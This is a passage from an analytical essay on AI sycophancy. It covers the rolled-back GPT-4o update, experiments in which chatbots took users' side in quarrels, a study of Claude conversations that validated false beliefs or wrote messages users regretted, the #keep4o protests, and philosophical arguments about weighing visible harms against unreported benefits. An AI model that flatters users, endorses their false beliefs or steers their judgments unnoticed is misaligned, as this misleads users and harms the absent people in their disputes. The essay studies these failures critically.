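Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Either way, the testers' impression conflicted with favourable numbers. OpenAI's process also gave that impression less weight, because certain safety tests could block a launch but concerns about personality had no such formal role. The company decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it.

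The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its release note, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes". But the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see there was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

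In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its release.

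These promises deal with much of what went wrong, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of how pleased users are. A user may be content for years with an assistant that always takes their side against their family. Volunteers who try new models early are also likely to be unusually keen users, so their opinions may not be representative.

### Why the public noticed

This episode doesn't fit well with a simple version of the claim that harms are easier to see than benefits. The harm was visible, but OpenAI's main measurements had not detected it. It was also spread across many users, which should have made it hard to notice, yet the company reversed the update within days.

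The most likely explanation is that the flattery was blatant. A single reply could be absurd enough to show to other people, so nobody needed to follow a user for months or compare two groups. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a *Times* report that people in the A/B test had liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users disliked it once it was public. Both can be true because an A/B test averages the reactions of everyone who takes part, while a public complaint needs only one person who finds the behaviour ridiculous.

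A milder update that made the model only a little more willing to take the user's side might well have remained in use. It could have won the A/B test by a smaller margin without producing anything worth complaining about. Rolling back the April update also left in place any flattery the earlier version already had.

### Flattery that users prefer

Flattery is common in models that nobody has withdrawn. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 11,587 prompts in their sycophancy study, published in *Science* in March 2026. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Readers had judged every writer in this set to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

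The live conversations described in the first section were one of three experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how the flattering reply or model changed participants' answers compared with the less flattering one.

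| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those given the less flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the flattering advice. The letters are closer to behaviour than participants' ratings of their own intentions, but writing a letter for an experiment is still easier than apologising to someone in real life.

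Participants still rated the flattering replies about 9–15% higher for quality. In two of the experiments, including the live chat, they also said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. They had more trust in the flattering model's competence and honesty, and often described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only agreeing with them. A developer that compared these models by approval or intended return visits would have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologise.

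People's opinion of a reply can also change without changing how much it influences them. Participants rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw a longer warning about the harm this could do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. So a user who has learned to distrust flattery and rates it lower may still come away more convinced that the other person was at fault.

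The experiments may exaggerate how much approval a developer would lose by reducing flattery. They compared replies that endorsed the user's actions with replies that disapproved of them, and left out neutral replies, partly because readers often took those as approval. A tactful assistant that raises the other person's point of view might get better ratings than one that simply disapproves. Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm tone had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. Developers may therefore be able to keep the warmth and remove much of the flattery, but they can't tell from ratings alone which of the two users are responding to.

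### Disagreement about what counts as flattery

In a July 2026 letter to *Science* about the study, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agrees that sycophancy is a predictable result of rewarding models for what users prefer, but questions how the study measured it. Meng objects that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not represent how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where they flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic, so fewer people would use it.

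Cheng and colleagues accept part of this in their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. They write that any single human comparison is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the quarrel because people often expect an AI to be impartial, and they got similar results with paid online workers as judges. They say it is still an open question whether close friends would flatter more or less than these strangers.

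The objection affects the 49% figure more than the experimental results. If friends flattered people as much as chatbots do, the models would no longer look unusual, but the participants who received flattering advice would still have been less willing to make amends than those who didn't.

Some measures of sycophancy may also penalise good listening. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies using a framework for receptive conversation, which includes showing that one has listened and putting points positively. The rewritten replies scored higher for sycophancy, mainly because the measure flagged nearly all of them as validating or more positive. Cheng and colleagues measured only whether a reply endorsed what the user had done, so this criticism may not apply to their results. But a developer that trained its model to score low on the broader measure could end up with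 an assistant that is merely cold, and users would have good reason to rate it badly.

### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used data from Claude to examine whether people rate their own everyday chats in the same way, which experiments can't show. They classified 1.5 million conversations by their potential for disempowerment, meaning whether the assistant's behaviour could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed stories of persecution. In others, it declared that an absent partner or relative was "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete messages that users then seemed to send.

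Severe cases were rare, though more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The most common kind, which could badly distort someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so a tendency to give higher ratings to conversations about relationships doesn't fully explain it.

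The results diverged when the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened:

| What the transcript suggested | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The user might come to hold a false belief, adopt borrowed values or act against their own | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had adopted a value judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
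| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

People who regretted sending a message written by Claude sometimes said so in the chat, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and gave poor ratings. People who had come to hold a false belief generally didn't know it was false, so they saw nothing to regret. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to harms that users haven't recognised.

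These figures show only a correlation. The researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different reply, and users who rate conversations are not typical of all users. A potentially harmful conversation may also do no harm. For example, someone whose partner really is abusive may give a thumbs-up because a blunt answer helped them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer to an adviser.

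Instead of training on raw ratings, developers often use a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer and provides a reward signal during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best from progressively larger sets of them. The share of disempowering replies among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew, so the preference model did not make the problem much worse, but it did not correct it either.

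### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a well-liked model that had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes. For GPT-4o's users, the switch was therefore partly a value change, though much else changed too.

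Users began protesting within hours of OpenAI removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes the loss of the model as the biggest complaint in a question-and-answer session that OpenAI's team held on Reddit. By 8 August, Sam Altman had promised that Plus subscribers could keep using it, adding, "We will watch usage" (quoted in Willison, 2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI soon restored the model by default for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Altman also promised to make GPT-5 warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o" (quoted in LatestLY, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes*, 2025).

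The protesters had several reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o during the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it, for example at work. Others objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice. One user complained that GPT-5 was "ignoring user emotions, and even daring to make demands", which could describe a rude assistant or one that had fairly asked the user to do something difficult. GPT-5 also had a technical fault on its first day that, according to Altman, made it seem much less intelligent, so some of the anger was unrelated to its values.

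These posts came from 381 accounts, and Lai warns that they may not reflect the views of the many people who experienced the change without posting about it. OpenAI also had other evidence, including what it later called clear feedback from a subset of its paying users, so it wasn't giving in only to a few hundred people on X. Still, everything it heard about the withdrawal came from people who were thinking about what they had lost.

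People who benefited from less flattery had little reason to speak up. If GPT-5 told a man he had been unfair to his brother, he couldn't know that GPT-4o would have taken his side, and he was unlikely to post about it. So nobody could tell from the protests how many people had benefited, or whether GPT-5 gave better advice about quarrels.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates how popular the model was with people who could still use it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Wu's collection of #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 contains 61,846 posts, excluding replies and reposts. But the protests did not stop the retirement,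 and OpenAI seems to have given more weight to the usage figures.

The people who missed GPT-4o had already influenced its successors, though. OpenAI said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The campaign failed to save GPT-4o, but it helped change how later models talked to everyone else. If those models only became warmer, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the change did little harm. If they also became more willing to take the user's side, some people may be worse off without knowing it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures that would show which happened.

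### When each push wins

Fear of visible harm and the wish for approval can push a developer towards the same change or towards opposite ones. The invented figures below show what a company might see in a month if each kind of conversation received 100,000 ratings.

| Update | Change in thumbs-up | Change in reported severe harms | When the visible record favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful with users in crisis | −500 | −10 | If one report outweighs 50 thumbs-up |
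| More flattering about quarrels | +2,000 | +10 | If one report counts for less than 200 thumbs-up |
| More flattering about draft emails | +2,000 | 0 | Always |
| More candid about quarrels | −2,000 | +10 | Never |

A company that faces lawsuits and press coverage will probably give one report of severe harm far more weight than 200 thumbs-up. It will then choose the cautious option wherever a change noticeably affects severe harms, even if most users dislike the result. For example, OpenAI decided in September 2025 to switch models in the middle of sensitive conversations, even though this overrode the user's choice of model.

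Most conversations never come near a crisis, so severe harms give the company almost no information about how its AI behaves in them. A slightly more flattering comment on a draft email won't lead to a lawsuit, so the company has to rely mainly on ratings and return visits. The push towards pleasing people is strongest in these conversations, and although each reply matters very little, there are a great many of them.

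A company can respond to both pressures by treating adults and teenagers differently. When OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it promised adults fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and said it had introduced a system in most markets to predict which users were under 18. This would give teenagers more protection while giving adults more of what they had asked for. That may be a sensible policy, but it would not necessarily give either group an assistant that tells them when they owe someone an apology.

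The more candid assistant does worst because it loses approval in ordinary quarrels and occasionally causes serious distress. A developer that looked only at the visible record and had no fear of lawsuits would still drop it because of its ratings.

Developers sometimes act against user ratings. OpenAI withdrew an update that its test users had liked, and Anthropic trained Claude to resist pressure from users who wanted it to agree with them about their relationships. Both companies could see the sycophancy for themselves, OpenAI through public ridicule and Anthropic through a classifier.

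## Whether visible harms should count for more

Some moral philosophers think that people who suffer have a stronger claim on us than people whose lives could merely go better. They would think so even if a developer could see every effect of a value change. They would therefore defend part of the greater attention that developers give to harms, which has so far looked like an error that better data would fix.

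If they are right, a harm deserves more weight because of how bad it is, but it doesn't follow that it deserves more weight because somebody saw it. The more candid assistant in the invented example produces 200,000 extra apologies and 200 cases of serious distress a month. Deciding from reports alone multiplies w, the weight of each case of distress, by 5,000, although nobody has judged that it should. If the update distresses two users equally badly, and one has a cousin at a newspaper who could report it, that user's distress is more visible but no worse. It is hard to think of a good argument for giving it more weight.

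A developer may reasonably treat a reported harm as more certain than an unmeasured benefit, but this justifies discounting the benefit only in proportion to the doubt about it. If the 200,000 apologies had a one-in-four chance of being real, they would count as 50,000, still more than the 20,000 needed to outweigh the distress. Reported harms need a discount too, because a report seldom establishes the cause, as the hobby group in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues showed.

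### Complaints as the start of moral inquiry

The philosopher John Dewey thought that people reflect on how they live mainly when something goes wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he held that habits guide most conduct without our noticing, until circumstances change and a habit stops working. People then feel uneasy, try to identify the problem, and test a solution by acting on it. New complaints and regrets are evidence that the solution has failed. Some complaints are unreasonable, though, and people sometimes feel regret only because an old habit is hard to break.

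Dewey also thought that power makes people worse at noticing problems. Someone in authority easily assumes that what he wants is right and, even with good intentions, is likely to be "isolated from the real needs of others". A company that sets the tone of an assistant for 100 million people is in a similar position. Its staff may agree that candour is good for people and never think of a woman who already apologises to a controlling partner for everything. They would learn from a single complaint by her that they had overlooked this kind of case, though even fifty more complaints like it would not show how common the problem is.

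The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson draws a similar lesson from the abolition of slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her example of John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without scruples. He came to look back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), Anderson argues that appeals to the Golden Rule did little to overcome support for slavery in America. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she describes how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work after abolition, and so helped to shape what everyone else understood by freedom. She concludes that a society is more likely to correct its moral biases when everyone affected can help design its experiments and interpret the results.

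This is a good reason to listen to complaints, but the visible record falls well short of Anderson's standard. When a man complains that the assistant took his sister's side, his sister is also affected, but she can't take part in the discussion. The comparison with slavery can also mislead. Enslaved people protested against those who had power over them, whereas a user who objects to candour may be protesting because the assistant has stopped siding with him in a quarrel he was winning.

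### What Kitcher does about people who don't complain

Philip Kitcher has turned Dewey's approach into a procedure. He traced how ethics developed in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and proposed a method for improving it in *Moral Progress* (2021). He argues that people make moral progress by recognising and resolving problems in how they live together, rather than by discovering truths that exist independently of us.

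Kellogg (2022), in a review titled *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists Kitcher's eleven principles. Under the first, a situation is morally problematic on its face if anyone resents the fact that accepted morality permits it, so a single distressed user would be enough. The later principles are stricter. A complaint is urgent only if well-informed representatives of the different perspectives, who start out sympathetic to the people complaining, would rank it among the most pressing. A solution is justified only if it would win approval in an ideal conversation that represents everyone with a stake in the old or new situation.

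If a developer followed these rules, complaints about the more candid assistant would start an inquiry but wouldn't settle it. Going back to the old version is also a change, so the conversation needs to include the people who would no longer receive apologies. Kitcher's method therefore gives visible harms priority in choosing what to discuss, but no extra weight in the decision.

The method is harder to apply to benefits nobody asked for. If progress means solving problems that people feel, an improvement nobody missed may not count as progress. Many moral benefits avoid this objection because somebody did feel the problem. The sister, for example, was hurt, even though it wouldn't have occurred to her to complain to an AI company. It is harder to account for benefits like a user becoming a little more generous in judging strangers he will never meet. Dewey leaves some room for these by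 pointing out that we don't know the results of experiments nobody has tried, so there may be better ways to live that nobody has thought to ask for.

Kitcher has a separate answer for people who suffer without complaining. He distinguishes problems of exclusion, where others ignore an oppressed group's complaints, from problems of false consciousness, where the oppressed have absorbed the prevailing judgments and don't protest. Listening more carefully to complaints can solve only problems of exclusion. Under his tenth principle, which addresses false consciousness, societies should periodically review whether they are right to treat certain ideals of life as unsuitable for certain groups, even when nobody has complained. They should decide how urgent a review is by estimating how much suffering and confinement there would be if the usual assumptions were wrong.

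An assistant could easily produce a case of this kind. It might keep advising a daughter to give up her own plans for her parents because she describes herself as dutiful, and she might thank it every time. She would never complain, so only a review that looked for the pattern would find it. However, Kitcher made the rule for restrictive ideals, and it measures urgency by suffering and confinement. Under the rule, a developer has a duty to search for silent harms but a much weaker reason to search for silent benefits.

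Kitcher's critics doubt that conversation can produce moral progress in the way he hopes. One commentator in his book calls much of moral progress "a history of power", in which the oppressed seized what nobody would give them. If that is right, we can infer from successful complaints who has power as well as who has suffered. OpenAI, for example, restored GPT-4o for paying users after users complained. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that Kitcher thinks our distant ancestors, talking over their band's problems "in the long cool hour", came closer to the right method than almost anyone since. A group of 100 million users and their relatives can't hold that kind of conversation.

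Kellogg worries instead that both conversation and power leave out how people's preferences change during a long conflict. The first complaints after a change in an AI's values come from people who formed their expectations under the old behaviour. A year later, some will still object and others will prefer the new version, but their first complaints don't show who will change their minds.

### Popper on suffering and happiness

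Karl Popper gave a reason for putting harms first that doesn't depend on who complains. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while nothing similar calls on us to increase the happiness of "a man who is doing well anyway". He added that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when the pleasure is one person's and the pain is another's. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a page on an advocacy website, quotes a fuller version of the passage, in which Popper admits that this point is not one for rational argument.

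Even if we accept the asymmetry, it doesn't justify giving all of a value change's harms priority over its benefits, because some of the benefits are also relief from suffering. The sister waiting for an apology may be suffering. Suppose that one in every hundred of the extra apologies ends a painful estrangement. The update then relieves 2,000 people of misery and causes 200 people serious distress. Someone who cared only about suffering could still favour it, as long as an estrangement is at least a tenth as bad as a case of serious distress. Under Popper's principle, a developer should ignore improvements for people who were already content, but should also find out how much unreported suffering the change relieves.

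In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) pointed out that if reducing suffering were the only aim, a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race would have a duty to use it. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Smart thought using it would be plainly wicked. He noted that Popper also had principles against intolerance and tyranny, which might forbid it, but argued that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would have to let that aim override those principles.

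Popper may never have held the view that Smart attacked. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in a later essay, also called *Negative utilitarianism*, that Smart had extracted it from some of Popper's remarks and that a charitable reader shouldn't attribute it to Popper. Either way, the ruler's weapon refutes only the view that suffering has absolute priority. A developer who held that view couldn't release any assistant, since every version distresses someone. The example doesn't refute the milder view that suffering counts several times as much as happiness of the same intensity, which philosophers still dispute. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* argues that nobody can plausibly and coherently maintain an asymmetry between suffering and happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* replies by listing philosophers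 who have defended one, including Epicurus, Schopenhauer and G. E. Moore, which shows that the view is respectable but not that it is true.

Popper's other argument, which is about knowledge, is probably more useful here. In *Utopia and Violence* (1948), he observed that people agree much more easily on the worst evils of their society than on an ideal form of life. He argued that evils are concrete because the people who suffer them can describe them to us, whereas we know ideal goods only from dreams and can proclaim them but not discuss them. Smart conceded that agreement is easier on evils, but thought too much had to be given up to get it. The point about agreement also holds for AI assistants, since people dispute the value of an apology more readily than the harm of a breakdown.

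But agreeing that something is bad doesn't make it visible. Everyone agrees that loneliness is bad, yet people in the French trial couldn't have reported that their chatbot was making them lonelier. *The Politics of Democracy*, a review that covers Popper's political thought, says that his gradual reformer turns against society's "greatest and most visible evils". A reformer who can't tell whether the most visible evils are also the greatest will work on them anyway.

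### Harms that nobody can undo

A suicide is also irreversible, whereas the man who didn't apologise this month can still do it next month. International environmental law has a rule that covers irreversible harm. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures against it on the grounds that the science is not fully certain.

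Irreversibility can change the result in the invented example. Suppose two of the 200 distressed users die by suicide. With the other cases weighted as before, the update does more good than harm only if each death counts for less than about 90,000 apologies. Many people would refuse to accept two deaths for any number of apologies. The deaths would matter just as much if nobody ever connected them with the assistant, so their weight doesn't depend on visibility.

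The developer, however, can reverse its decision. When a company can learn more by waiting, it makes sense to hold back a change that might kill people, because most of the apologies this postpones can still happen later. That argument supports a delay while somebody investigates the risk. If nobody is investigating, the delay has no end and the lost benefits keep adding up.

Precaution also applies to the version already in use. A flattering assistant may encourage someone to cut off a dying father, and they can't apologize to him once he has died. It may agree with a user who sees no reason to go on living. If both versions carry some risk of irreversible harm, a rule against taking such risks forbids both. The developer then has to compare their risks, and the visible harms will make whichever version has drawn the press coverage look riskier than it is.

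### The victims of reversing a change

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling described how much more strongly people respond to a known victim. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation, many strangers will send money for her. If a hospital system will deteriorate without a tax, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, few people will be upset. The girl is an identified life, while the hospital's future patients are statistical lives, because we can predict roughly how many will die but not who.

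Some philosophers think the difference matters morally. They argue that the girl faces almost certain death without the money, while each future patient loses only a small chance of survival, so she can object more strongly than any one of them. The usual reply is that each patient who eventually dies loses exactly as much as she would have, and that our not knowing their names doesn't make that loss any smaller.

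Even if identified people do have a stronger claim, this is a weak reason to reverse an update. Before the release, everyone it might affect is a statistical person. Afterwards, some of the distressed users can be identified, but reversing the update can't undo what has already happened to them. The developer owes them help and perhaps compensation. A reversal would protect next month's 200 and leave next month's 200,000 worse off, and nobody can yet name the people in either group.

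The two groups differ only later, when most of next month's distressed users will know that they are in distress, while the people who miss an apology will never learn that they would have received one. They are harder to identify than Schelling's hospital patients, whose deaths are recorded. That explains why nobody speaks for them, but it doesn't make their loss smaller.

Knowing who is at risk can also matter because it shows whether the risk is shared evenly. A risk of 1 in 50,000 is easier to accept if everyone shares it, especially since most people are sometimes the user in a quarrel and sometimes the absent relative. In practice, the risk is unlikely to be even. If people with a history of severe depression face a risk of 1 in 500, they can fairly object that they are put in greater danger so that other people can reconcile. That objection is fair even before anyone is harmed, and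 it would be just as fair if no newspaper ever reported a case.

### Objections to invoking unseen benefits

Companies have a reason to believe in unseen benefits, because a developer facing a lawsuit could always answer that its assistant has quietly made millions of people kinder. The number of users limits this claim, but not by much. Of the 10 million users who bring a conflict in the example, 7 million wouldn't have apologised under the old version. If the company claimed that the new version led all of them to apologise, it could excuse 70,000 cases of serious distress at the exchange rate of 100 apologies to one case. Popper warned against something similar when he wrote that we must not treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the lasting happiness of another.

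The claim can also be unfalsifiable. If a developer says that an update's benefits never get reported, a lack of reports can't count against the claim. But this is a fault in how the developer has stated it. No study could disprove "the update makes people better", but a large enough one could disprove "the update raises the rate of apology from 30% to 32% within a month". It seems fair to give no credit for a benefit until the developer has said how large it is, who receives it and what result would show that it doesn't exist. Critics who say that an assistant is slowly eroding people's judgment should meet the same standard.

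A third objection is that the developer, not the users, decided what counts as kindness or good reasoning. This objection would remain even if the benefit were real and measured. Popper thought that trying to make people happy leads us to try to impose our own "higher" values on them, and that governments should leave happiness to private effort. A user who wants help wording a text message hasn't asked for moral improvement. The worry is more than theoretical, because the experiment by Teng and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments without their noticing.

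Part of the objection fails because no version of the assistant is neutral. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to make amends, so a company that keeps a flattering assistant also influences how its users treat others. Raising the sister's point of view is not always paternalism either, because paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and this is done for the sister's good. But the company is still acting on behalf of someone it has never heard from, relying on the account of the person she is quarrelling with.

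How the assistant exerts its influence also matters. If it mentions a fact the user has left out, or asks how the message will sound to the recipient, the user can see the argument and reject it, which they can't do if hidden instructions have it steer them towards a conclusion. A developer could go further and count a benefit only if users endorse it on reflection, which is roughly Dewey's test. But people whose values have shifted may well endorse the shift. The evidence would be more convincing if the sister agreed, or if people who had never used the new version judged its users to be fairer.

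Philosophers who define progress as problem-solving run into a similar difficulty. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein (2025) argues that Rahel Jaeggi can't call any particular change progress without favouring liberal values over the alternatives. A developer that calls its users' new habits an improvement is also relying on values that some of those users reject. It can at least publish those values so that people know what they are disagreeing with.

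### What evidence could settle

| Disagreement | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the update cause the distress that people reported? | Largely, by comparing users of the old and new versions |
| How many extra apologies did it produce? | Yes, with a large enough study |
| Which users face the greatest risk? | Yes, though rare harms need a great deal of data |
| Were the apologies warranted? | Partly, by asking both sides, but fair-minded people would still disagree about some quarrels |
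| How many apologies outweigh one case of serious distress? | No |
| Do people at high risk have a special claim to protection? | No |
| Should a company try to make its users kinder at all? | No, though it could find out what users and their relatives think |

People with different values can still reach the same decision. Suppose one employee at a company thinks that a case of serious distress outweighs 50 apologies, and another thinks it outweighs 500. With 200 cases a month, the first would keep the update if it produced more than 10,000 extra apologies a month, and the second if it produced more than 100,000. If a study found 200,000, both would keep the update, and if it found 5,000, neither would. They would disagree only if the number fell between their two thresholds.

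Neither result would change the mind of a colleague who believed that no number of apologies could justify one case of serious distress. To do that, the study would have to measure how much suffering the apologies had relieved.

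## Ways to measure the benefits that no one reports

A company that wants to know how many apologies an update led to has to ask users, because almost nobody will report one unprompted. The most direct method is to leave some users on the old version and compare the two groups later. Other methods cost less or reach people an experiment can't, but each misses something.

### Holdout groups and staggered release

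The company keeps a holdout group on the old version, waits some weeks, and then asks users of both versions whether they apologised after their last quarrel. Because the company chose the groups at random, a difference too large to be due to chance probably comes from the update.

Online platforms have a lot of practice measuring benefits that no one reports. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which covers a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. But a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and the usual measures are clicks, likes and return visits.

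The company should write down the benefit it expects before it sees any results, for example that 32% of users, rather than 30%, will apologise within four weeks. Otherwise it can search through outcomes until one looks good. If an update does nothing and the company checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. *SQR* (2018), a paper on releasing software in stages, reports that most long-term holdouts end "without any learning". It recommends them only when a company has a clear objective.

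The timing of the questions matters too. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group. A change to an app affected page views in the first week, but the effect had faded by the end of the third week. Similarly, a candid assistant might surprise people into apologising for a month, until they learn to ignore it. But if the company waits too long to ask, people will have forgotten what they did.

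A staggered release is a cheaper version of the same idea, because the company doesn't have to maintain the old version for long. A random half of users might get the update now and the rest eight weeks later, and the company can compare the two groups in the meantime. But the company will miss any benefit that takes more than eight weeks to appear, because by then everyone has the update.

The company can also shrink the study by waiting until a user first mentions a quarrel, then picking a version at random before the assistant replies. Both groups then contain the same kinds of people, and about 8,400 answers per group are enough. As shown earlier, a survey of all users needs about 825,000 per group, because only one user in ten brings a conflict to the assistant. This design can't detect the effects of candour in other conversations, such as when blunt comments on an essay teach a user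 to take criticism better at home.

Paying people to answer is affordable for a large company. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), researchers paid 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI $4 each for a ten-minute survey, and offered $10 for a second survey about a year later. At $10 an answer, the smaller study would cost $168,000 and the larger one $16.5 million. Sigerson and colleagues mention other drawbacks, including the engineering work of keeping two versions running and the loss to users who go without a better one. They add that the product often keeps changing during a long experiment. After a year, a holdout group would differ from everyone else by a dozen updates, and the company couldn't tell which update had made people apologise.

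Outside researchers can't switch users between versions, but they can ask people to stop using assistants altogether. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned those selected to abstain from AI assistants or to a control group. It invited participants to another survey two weeks after the main study ended, to see whether any changes had lasted. This design measures the effect of using an assistant at all, so a developer can't use it to learn whether a candid version is better than a flattering one.

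### Spillover, drop-out and consent

Holdout studies assume that the version one person uses doesn't affect anyone else in the study. This assumption fails when people in the study quarrel with each other. If a woman with the new version apologises to her brother, who has the old one, he may well apologise back, and the company then counts his apology in the holdout group. If such replies raise the holdout group's apology rate by half a percentage point, a true effect of two points will look like one and a half.

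This hardly matters when the study includes a few thousand strangers out of 100 million users, but it does when half of all users have the update. The company could assign whole towns to one version or the other, so that most relatives and friends share it. But people in the same town resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by

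1 + (people per town − 1) × similarity within towns

With 1,000 people from each town and a similarity of only 0.01, the 8,400 per group becomes about 92,000.

Drop-out can make an update look beneficial when it has no effect. Suppose 30% of users apologise after quarrels under either version, but the update annoys a tenth of the people who receive it so much that they leave and ignore the survey. If only 10% of those who leave apologise, the rate among those who stay is 29 ÷ 0.9, or 32.2%, which looks like the two-point benefit the company hoped for. The remedy is to keep contacting people who leave. *Living with AI Companions* did this with people who had given up chatbots, and recorded their use as zero.

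Consent is harder to settle. Companies generally run A/B tests without asking each user, which keeps the sample representative but leaves people unaware that they are in an experiment. A company that asks first will get volunteers, who may be unusually open to criticism. One that doesn't can at least ask permission for the later survey and explain the experiment afterwards. A holdout is easiest to justify when nobody knows which version is better. If a company already has good evidence that an update prevents suicides, it shouldn't keep the old version running just to have a comparison.

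### Random samples of conversations

Complaints don't show how many similar conversations went well, or went badly without anyone complaining. Reviewing a random sample of conversations lets a company estimate both. Suppose 50 users complain in a month that the assistant lectured them about a quarrel. The company reviews a random 10,000 of the month's 10 million conversations about quarrels and finds that the assistant lectured the user in 3% of them. That implies about 300,000 such conversations, give or take 33,000. Roughly one in 6,000 of them led to a complaint, a detection probability the company could only guess before sampling.

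If staff spent five minutes on each conversation, the sample would take them more than 800 hours. An AI classifier would take much less staff time but makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of real lectures and wrongly flags 2% of other conversations, a true rate of 3% will appear as 4.6%. Staff can correct for this by checking a random subset of its labels.

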